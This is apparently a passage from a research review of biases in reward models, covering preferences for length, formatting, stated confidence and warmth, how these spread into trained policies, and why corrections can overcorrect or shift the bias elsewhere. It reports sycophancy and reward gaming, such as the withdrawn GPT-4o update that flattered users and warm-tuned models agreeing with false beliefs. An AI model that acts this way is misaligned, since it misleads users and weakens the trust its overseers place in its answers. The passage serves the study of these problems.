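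Removing the formatting seems to have changed the content. The researchers told GPT-4o to strip the Markdown from responses without altering what they said, but the better safety responses shrank from an average of 385 tokens to 172. Formatting symbols are unlikely to have made up more than half of the text. Comparing the plain and Markdown versions therefore does not isolate the reward models' preference for formatting.

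RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so a good score doesn't show that a reward model scores hedged answers fairly. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest hard accuracy in the table, yet it lost 27 points in Fein and colleagues' hedging test.

### Requests without a single right answer

To create a wrong answer with an attractive style, researchers need to know which answer is wrong, so they tend to use questions about facts, maths and code. When Liu, Yao and colleagues chose their chat prompts, they removed 286 that didn't involve factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?" Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their study is mostly limited to tasks with checkable answers, although many important tasks are hard to check. People are more likely to disagree about the right tone for comfort, advice or a difficult letter than for a factual answer, such as the capital of Australia.

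JudgeBiasBench can include such requests because it starts from people's preferences. But its method assumes that the style never affects quality. The two students who checked the pairs were told that the added feature "is never a reason to prefer a response". That assumption is wrong for a condolence note. If Gemini removed the sympathy from the better note and added it to the worse one, their ranking might reverse. The filter would then probably discard the pair, leaving the benchmark with cases where tone matters less.

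*SteerRM* (2026) includes a small test of politeness, a style close to emotional tone. Adding minor politeness markers to the worse responses lowered a Skywork reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. This is only weak evidence of a bias towards a friendly tone, because politeness can matter to some users and the markers also add words.

Another way to include open-ended requests is to use people's votes without rewriting anything. Liu, Miao and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs from Arena in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the user chose the shorter one. The five reward models they tested agreed with these votes 32.8% of the time on average, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%.

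This seems to show a strong bias towards length, but the way the researchers chose the pairs makes a low score likely. If 60% of users preferred the longer answer in every pair, a reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would match the majority every time. The same model would have zero accuracy if researchers kept only the votes for the shorter answer. RM-Bench avoids this problem in its factual pairs, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how many people like it. A fair test based on votes would also need pairs in which users chose the longer answer, to check whether the reward model favours length more often than people do.

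A similar test for tone would need both factual questions and requests that call for warmth, such as condolence notes. If the test had only factual questions, a reward model that ignored tone would look ideal.

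## What a model trained on such rewards learns

Scoring fixed pairs of answers measures what a reward model prefers, but not how those preferences will change the writing of a policy trained on it. The policy writes its own answers during training, so a slight preference for something it can easily add, such as length, may change its writing more than a strong preference for a trait it almost never shows. To learn which preferences have an effect, researchers have to train a policy and compare its answers before and after.

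### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with Llama-7B, a small language model by current standards. They trained a reward model on each of their three datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons), Stack (Stack Exchange upvotes) and RLCD (conversations written by a language model). They then trained a policy on each reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a drift penalty.

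| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

WebGPT had the smallest imbalance in its votes, but its policy's answers more than doubled in length, probably because its reward model learned little besides a preference for longer answers. The reward model agreed with raters on only 61.5% of new pairs, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. When content is hard to judge, a reward model's scores can depend mostly on a weak but simple clue such as length.

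The last row of the table comes from comparing answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. They then averaged these gains, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers before training and 100 after:

| Length band | Answers before | Answers after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
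|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 tokens | 60 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 140–159 tokens | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 200–219 tokens | 10 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The overall average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.80, a gain of 0.55. Within the three length bands, the gains are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The bands contain 70, 60 and 70 answers, so the weighted average gain is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0) / 200 = 0.10. When length is held roughly constant, 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18% of the gain, remains. The rest comes from the policy moving most of its answers into the longest band, which already had the highest rewards.

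This calculation compares answers from before and after training within the same length bands, and on WebGPT and Stack the lengths overlapped little. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the drift penalty tripled. The WebGPT answers then grew only to 120 tokens, and the share of the gain not due to length was still 15.1%.

The figure for Stack may understate how much that policy depended on length. The researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens, and the Stack answers were already close to that limit before training, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

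Reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers by itself. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on a harmlessness reward model whose scores fell slightly with length, the answers didn't get longer.

Gains "due to length" include everything that came with the extra length, so the 2% for WebGPT doesn't mean that the other 98% was padding. When asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained its choice at length. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, its answer grew from one sentence before training to a long paragraph afterwards, which concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The band calculation would count both changes as gains from length, although the first answer improved and the second mainly got longer.

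### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

On WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens. An answer of that length received a reward of 1, and an answer of 100 or 212 tokens received about 0.64. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, and the average length of each method's answers in tokens.

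| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight untrained samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the learned reward did not do detectably better than the formula.

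The result is ambiguous because the raters were LLM judges designed to imitate people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves be biased towards length. If so, both policies may have won by being longer without being better. It is also possible that longer answers really were more useful, and that the learned reward model had picked up little beyond that.

The judges' preference for length alone can't explain all of the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight samples gave longer answers on average than training with the length formula, but those answers won much less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty caused this difference. Repetitive text would be unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. On Stack, however, all four methods produced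 about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time, as would be expected if the judges responded only to length.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how much training lengthens answers. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested give verbose answers lower scores, so a policy trained on them might not lengthen its answers at all. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a 2026 study of an uncorrected reward model whose scores stopped rising with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. Such a model would reward a policy for expanding very short answers but give it little extra reward for lengthening them further.

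### From a few hundred pairs to a new habit

A preference for formatting is easier to trace from the data to the policy, because researchers can remove formatting from the training data and then add back a known amount. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with bold text and lists. They deleted every example with the formatting from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

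When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data (no more than about 500 pairs), the resulting reward model preferred the version with a list 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. For bold text, the figure rose from 57.5% to 88%. Even at 0.14% of the data, the pairs raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

So few pairs probably had such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting. The reward model could tell them apart only by formatting, and no other pairs taught it the opposite preference. In ordinary data, answers that differ in formatting also differ in content, so 500 ordinary pairs would probably have less influence.

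Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to select the highest-scoring of several samples from one policy. This raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. For the training experiments they started from a different model, which almost never used bold text.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
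|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline direct preference optimisation | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative direct preference optimisation | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

For direct preference optimisation, the biased reward model ranked the policy's own answers to form the preference pairs. The policy generated all its answers before training in the offline version, and generated new answers for each of three training rounds in the iterative version.

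The difference matters most for a rare feature. If 0.4% of answers contain bold text and the policy writes five answers per prompt, only about 2% of prompts will have an answer with bold text for the reward model to prefer, assuming bold text is equally likely on every prompt. Once 4.2% of answers contain it, about 19% of prompts will have one, so the next round has far more such answers to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues also reset the drift penalty each round so that it measures distance from the latest policy. A feature too rare to grow much in one round of moderate training can therefore become common over several.

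In other runs, a reward model trained without the added pairs also increased the use of bold text and lists, so the pairs weren't necessary for formatting to spread. An earlier public model, trained from the same starting point with an ordinary reward model, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

It is harder to say whether the answers got better. The iterative policy's win rate on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, and PPO's rose to 28.8%. But the benchmark corrects only for length, and its judge is a version of GPT-4. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred versions with bold text over otherwise identical answers. Accuracy on school maths problems, which doesn't depend on a judge model's preferences, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative training and fell to 73.6% with PPO.

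More recently, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew over repeated training. OpenAI found that the reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy instruction, but the words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI also found many such words in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. According to OpenAI, rewarded answers became training examples, which made the next model more likely to write the same words.

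### Training and stated confidence

The closest evidence on how training affects assertiveness comes from confidence scores. Leng and colleagues compared two public models with versions trained further on preferences, one with PPO and the other with direct preference optimisation. When prompted to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the original models gave a range of scores, while the further-trained versions mostly gave high ones.

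To test whether the reward model was responsible, they trained their own policies in three runs. The first used ordinary prompts. The second added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer. The third used the same modified prompts with a reward model corrected for its preference for high confidence. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, when the model reasoned before answering.

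| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.7% | 44.4 | 86% |
| Ordinary prompts | 41.1% | 47.3 | 88% |
| Confidence requested | 40.8% | 55.4 | 96% |
| Confidence requested, corrected reward model | 43.7% | 42.8 | 87% |

Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column adds this gap to the accuracy, which gives the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every level. Accuracy hardly changed, but the implied confidence rose by ten points when the uncorrected reward model did the scoring. Since the last two runs differed only in the reward model, the uncorrected model's preference for high confidence scores is the likely cause.

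Training on ordinary prompts had less consistent effects. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B the calibration error fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons. Better accuracy can reduce the error even while confidence rises. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the implied confidence from 98.5% to 99.6%, which narrowed the gap between them. When the reward model scored stated confidence, the error rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

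A policy that writes "Confidence: 9" more often won't necessarily drop "I think" from its ordinary answers. Hosking and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had made Llama 2 more assertive, but they didn't isolate the effect of a reward model.

More recent work has not closed this gap. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) still cites reward models' preference for high confidence as a cause of overconfident policies. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces overconfident scores to particular components of language models, but leaves comparing the models before and after RLHF to future work.

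*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increases a model's confidence. It used ArmoRM, one of the models that preferred high confidence scores in Leng and colleagues' tests. But in this study, higher confidence means that the policy concentrated its probability on fewer possible words. A policy could become almost certain to write "I'm not sure", which would count as high confidence by this measure even though the text is not assertive.

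### Training a model to be warm

The best-controlled experiments on emotional tone use fine-tuning on example responses instead of a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. The rewrites used empathy, informal language and phrases that validated the user. The researchers then fine-tuned five language models to imitate the rewrites.

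The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the claim, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

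Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible, not fine-tuning in general:

- The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
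- On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test.

Telling a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The rewrites changed more than tone, because validating a user is close to agreeing with them. That could explain some of the extra agreement with false beliefs, but it is a weaker explanation for the additional errors on questions where the user stated no belief.

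This evidence about reward models is indirect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, but their experiments don't test this. Fine-tuning on warm rewrites teaches a model to imitate warm text, but doesn't penalise mistakes in the new answers it later writes. A reward model that favours warmth may also penalise errors, which would push the policy to stay accurate. Still, the experiments show that changing a model's tone can also change its accuracy, so developers who find that a reward model favours warm answers should check the trained policy's accuracy too.

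### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved rewards. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

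OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

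OpenAI's trial of the update before release didn't reveal its sycophancy, as the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The update also generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

The case is good evidence that changing the rewards can change a deployed model's manner, but weaker evidence about which reward caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company doesn't say whether a trained reward model produced the thumbs signal.

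OpenAI's account also doesn't separate emotional tone from agreement. Shapira and colleagues say that in their own experiments, too, a higher reward for agreeing with a user may partly be a reward for sounding encouraging, assertive or less hedged. Length may also be involved. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study in which policies trained to exploit only a preference for length also became more sycophantic, and policies trained to exploit only sycophancy also wrote longer answers. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, then measure warmth, agreement and length separately.

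## What happens when the preference is removed

If a reward model's preference for long answers is purely a bias, developers should be able to remove it without making the reward model worse at recognising good answers, or the policy worse at writing them. If either gets worse, the preference was partly justified or the correction also removed something else.

Corrections can act on the training, the score or the model's internals. During training, Kim and colleagues add pairs that separate length from content, while Zhao and colleagues fit a curve relating length to reward, then train the reward model until its scores no longer follow the curve. Other corrections leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards. Some subtract a fixed penalty per token, while *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) subtracts an estimate of how much of the reward comes from length. Others edit the internal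 representation, the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score. Shinoda and colleagues find neurons whose activity tracks a style and fix them at their median values, while Fein and colleagues subtract a whole direction from the representation.

### Subtracting a direction

The output layer of a reward model multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Fein and colleagues change the representation just before this step. To correct for length, they take concise and verbose versions of correct maths answers and average the representations of each group. They subtract the concise average from the verbose one and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction, p. For any new answer with representation h, they then remove the part that lies along p:

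corrected h = h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the correction removes the component of h along p entirely.

In an invented example with two numbers per answer, the verbose answers average (4, 5) and the concise ones average (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The output layer has weights of 1 and 0.5.

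| | Long wrong answer | Short right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Representation h | (2, 6) | (4, 1) |
| Original reward | 2 + 3 = 5.0 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| p · h | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Corrected h | (−1.6, 1.2) | (2.08, −1.56) |
| Corrected reward | −1.0 | 1.3 |

The wrong answer led by 0.5 points before the correction, and the right one leads by 2.3 after it. But correcting every representation this way is equivalent to changing the output weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3). If the first number in each representation mainly tracks correctness, correctness now counts for less than half as much as before. This happens because the verbose answers in the sample also had a higher first number, and the method removes any average difference between the two groups, whether or not it is length.

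In practice the correction did little harm. In the maths test, it reduced both DeBERTa's preference for verbose answers and the newer models' penalty on them, without lowering accuracy on concise answers. On RewardBench 2, which has much more varied prompts, DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B it rose from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected when a correction removes a penalty on length.

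Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but their criterion would have allowed a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each school maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers improved for four of the five reward models. For that test the researchers computed a new direction from AlpacaEval answers, because the best direction to remove depends on the kind of text.

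Correcting for hedging gave a clearer result. The researchers computed the direction from answers with and without their hedge, and removing it left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. Every reward model then preferred the direct answer on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged answer where it hadn't. The models no longer penalized doubt in general, and their remaining preference depended on reliability, which is good evidence that much of the penalty was a bias.

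The same method can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues removed the directions associated with their low, medium and high confidence labels, then recalculated the correlation between each reward model's favoured label and its correctness.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
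| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed most of it for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been the best calibrated of the five. A preference for high stated confidence can therefore be mostly bias in one reward model and partly informative in another. At α = 1.5, the correction overshoots and reverses the component at half its original size.

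When the preference was for agreement with the user, no such correction made the reward models less favourable to users' wrong suggestions without also making them less favourable to correct ones or causing some other loss.

### Overcorrection

A correction can also remove some of the preference that was justified. Bu and colleagues tested two earlier methods for this on the WebGPT comparisons. One method balances the training pairs so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter. The other, ODIN, trains separate outputs for quality and length and then discards the length output. Their own method keeps both outputs and adds a third, which estimates from the prompt how much length should count.

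| Reward model | Agreement with raters | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which raters chose the longer answer "length-sensitive", and treat the extra errors on them as overcorrection. However, this label depends on which answer raters chose, not on whether the question needed a long answer, so it also covers pairs in which a rater picked a padded answer by mistake. Any reward model that stops favouring length will make more errors on length-sensitive pairs.

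Zhao and colleagues' correction produced the same pattern of results, with slightly lower accuracy overall. They argue that accuracy fell because the model lost a shortcut, not because it became less able. The drop of three to four points in Bu and colleagues' table could have either cause, because length helps to predict votes whether or not the raters were right to favour it.

Bu and colleagues got better evidence by training a policy on each reward model and having GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a baseline, the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. The baseline's answers averaged 261 tokens. When the reward model had been trained on balanced data, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. They won 25% of the comparisons with the baseline and lost 45%.

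Almost all of that deficit came from one half of the prompts. Where raters had originally chosen the longer answer, the short answers won 20% and lost 56%. On the other half they won 30% and lost 34%. A bias toward length in GPT-4o's judgments would probably have hurt the short answers about equally in both halves, so some of the questions do seem to have needed longer answers. The adaptive policy, at 228 tokens, won 37% and lost 28%. These percentages are consistent with 50 prompts in each half, which is too few to establish that the adaptive policy was better (p ≈ 0.3). The overall result for balanced data is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02).

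A fixed penalty per token is especially likely to overcorrect, because the reward doesn't rise steadily with length. In the curves Zhao and colleagues fitted, the reward rose steeply for short answers, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest ones. A penalty large enough to cancel the steep rise is therefore too large for longer answers.

Average accuracy can also hide overcorrection. Shinoda and colleagues applied the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to the FsfairX reward model, which replaced the model's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. On RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard pairs, where the right answer is the plainer one, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy pairs, where the right answer is the more elaborate one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

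Shinoda and colleagues' own method avoided this reversal but changed little. FsfairX's accuracy on the hard pairs fell slightly, to 49.0%. One of the five features they corrected for was exclamation marks, the closest their study comes to emotional tone. On pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2%. Those figures are consistent with 69 and 70 correct judgments out of 97, a difference of one pair.

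In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to predict people's choices while minimising the mutual information between its outputs and a feature such as length. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, whether or not the relationship is linear, so this method can also remove nonlinear relationships. They report better results than earlier corrections on several benchmarks, including tests of school maths and general knowledge. But driving the mutual information to zero is right only if length has nothing to do with quality. If longer answers are better more often than not, even a perfect reward model's outputs would contain some information about length.

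### A length penalty with side effects

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment on what else changes when a policy is pushed to write shorter answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

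reward = original reward − λ × tokens / 100

They trained the policy four times each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. At the highest setting, 100 extra tokens lowered the score by 8 points. The table compares that setting with no penalty (λ = 0). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while in TriviaQA the model answers in its own words.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
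| MMLU accuracy | no change | no change |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Training with the penalty made the policy much less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and called the correction a success. Accuracy and confidence stayed the same when the policy was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift, not reinforcement learning in general. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

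The paper calls this bias substitution, meaning that when the penalty blocks one way of earning reward, the policy shifts to another. Hedges add words, so a penalty on length discourages them, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. This is a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence, but that rise is only 0.04. The 15-point loss on TriviaQA is more serious and could have a simpler cause, such as the policy leaving out steps that help it reach the right answer.

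The experiment also doesn't show that removing a real length bias does harm. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the newer reward models that already penalise extra words in maths answers. The researchers chose the size of their own length penalty instead of estimating how much this model favoured length, so their penalty may mostly have added a new preference for short answers.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

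Benchmarks such as RM-Bench have a reward model score a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from such a set can guarantee that a correction has removed a bias rather than moved it to another style marker or lowered quality. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The result of training depends on which traits go together in the policy's own answers, and the test set doesn't contain that information.

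The proof needs only three features, which we can call length, confidence and usefulness. True quality is usefulness alone. The reward is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length. In the test set, the features are unrelated. In the policy's answers before training, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but length may be correlated with the other two.

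Training raises usefulness in two ways. The reward model pays for usefulness directly, and it also pays for length, which brings usefulness with it if the two are correlated. If the drift penalty has a weight of 1, the averages after training are:

- With the original reward: usefulness = 1 + correlation of length and usefulness
- With the corrected reward: usefulness = 1

The correction therefore changes usefulness by minus its correlation with length, and confidence by minus its own correlation with length. The table shows these changes for four starting policies.

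| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with usefulness | Change in confidence | Change in usefulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so any benchmark score is the same for each row.

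In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls when the correction removes length. This still counts as substitution under the paper's definition, which includes changes in either direction, though the term is odd when the trait that falls was unwanted. If the correlation is negative, as in the table, confidence rises instead, and the proof still holds.

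The theorem means that benchmark scores can't be guaranteed to be right, but they could still be right most of the time. Researchers can also partly get around the theorem if the test set consists of the policy's own answers, by giving more weight to answers with high rewards to estimate the effect of training. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the policy rarely produced before.

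Benchmarks that only count correct rankings also miss changes in the size of the gaps between rewards. Halving every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged but halves the pressure on the policy. Corrections often change these gaps. The projection by Fein and colleagues, for instance, generally narrowed the average gap between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2. A correction can therefore change what a policy learns without changing how the reward model ranks any of the test pairs.

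To find out what a correction does, researchers have to apply the original and the corrected reward model to the same starting policy, by training or by best-of-N selection, and compare the resulting answers. They need to measure the change in true quality and in every other style marker they consider irrelevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that these measurements are enough to tell the possible outcomes apart, though this follows almost directly from how it defines those outcomes. It recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two starting policies from different model families.

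If quality falls, the paper suggests repeating the comparison with weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the style probably contributed something useful, and the preference for it was at least partly justified. This is the most direct test of whether a preference is a bias, but it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and can miss changes in style markers that nobody measures. Emotional tone isn't on the recommended list, so a correction could pass while making a policy's answers colder.

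### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published studies of corrections and finds none that reports all of this evidence. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, according to either the original results or new tests. Another 12 report that the policy's answers improved but not what happened to the other style markers. The remaining 13 don't measure the effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, although a correction for length is likely to affect it. Many of these corrections may have worked well, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

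The new tests covered two methods, the score adjustment from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and the projection from a paper by Fein and colleagues, whose two lead authors also worked on the review. On AlpacaEval prompts, the score adjustment reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and three had a stronger correlation with length than before the correction.

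An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an essay prompt has answers of 400 and 500 tokens that score 5.0 and 4.8, and a factual question has answers of 20 and 30 tokens that score 2.0 and 1.8. Across all four answers, the reward rises by about 0.7 points per 100 tokens, although the shorter answer to each prompt scores higher. Subtracting that trend increases the shorter essay's lead from 0.2 to about 0.9. Since a policy's answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt, the correction would make an existing preference for short answers much stronger.

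Removing the preference had mixed effects on quality. After the score adjustment, the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers rose for two reward models and fell for two others. Accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points for one model. The projection improved quality for four of the five reward models.

### BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer chooses its corrections separately for each dataset. It changes only the weights of the output layer, which has the same effect as removing a direction from the representation, as in the two-number example above. It finds the direction for each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that change the attribute. It then picks the correction strength that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.

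For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and how much each correction would change the rewards. It doesn't use people's choices to rank them. One version applies only the top correction, and the other combines several. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models with the combined version. The "RRM" column shows the gain from a competing method that retrains the reward model on additional pairs.

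| Test | Gain from BiasReducer | Gain from RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 8.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Arena pairs | 18.0 points | 4.8 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 6.9 points | 4.6 points |

The largest gain, the RM-Mistral-7B reward model's improvement from 20.3% to 56.1% on the Arena test, is also the hardest to interpret. The test contains only pairs in which the user chose the shorter answer, so a reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would get every pair right. The improvement could mean that RM-Mistral-7B stopped favouring length, or that it began to favour shorter answers even when users preferred longer ones.

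The other two tests have a similar limitation, because they also always give the better answer the less attractive style. A correction that goes too far therefore scores well on all three. The score adjustment that Shinoda and colleagues tested raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard pairs by 30 points, far more than BiasReducer's average gain, but it did so by reversing the preference. BiasReducer's limit on lost accuracy makes such a reversal less likely, because the longer answer is better in many ordinary pairs. Reporting accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs alongside the hard ones would directly test whether BiasReducer reverses the preference.

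Liu and colleagues also tested how the corrected rewards affect policies, which is closer to the evidence needed given the theorem. They used RM-Mistral-7B, with and without the correction, to select answers from two policies of different families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and to train both with GRPO. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the corrected rewards led to answers with less unnecessary verbosity, less sycophancy and about the same quality. If removing the preference did not reduce quality, much of the preference was probably bias.

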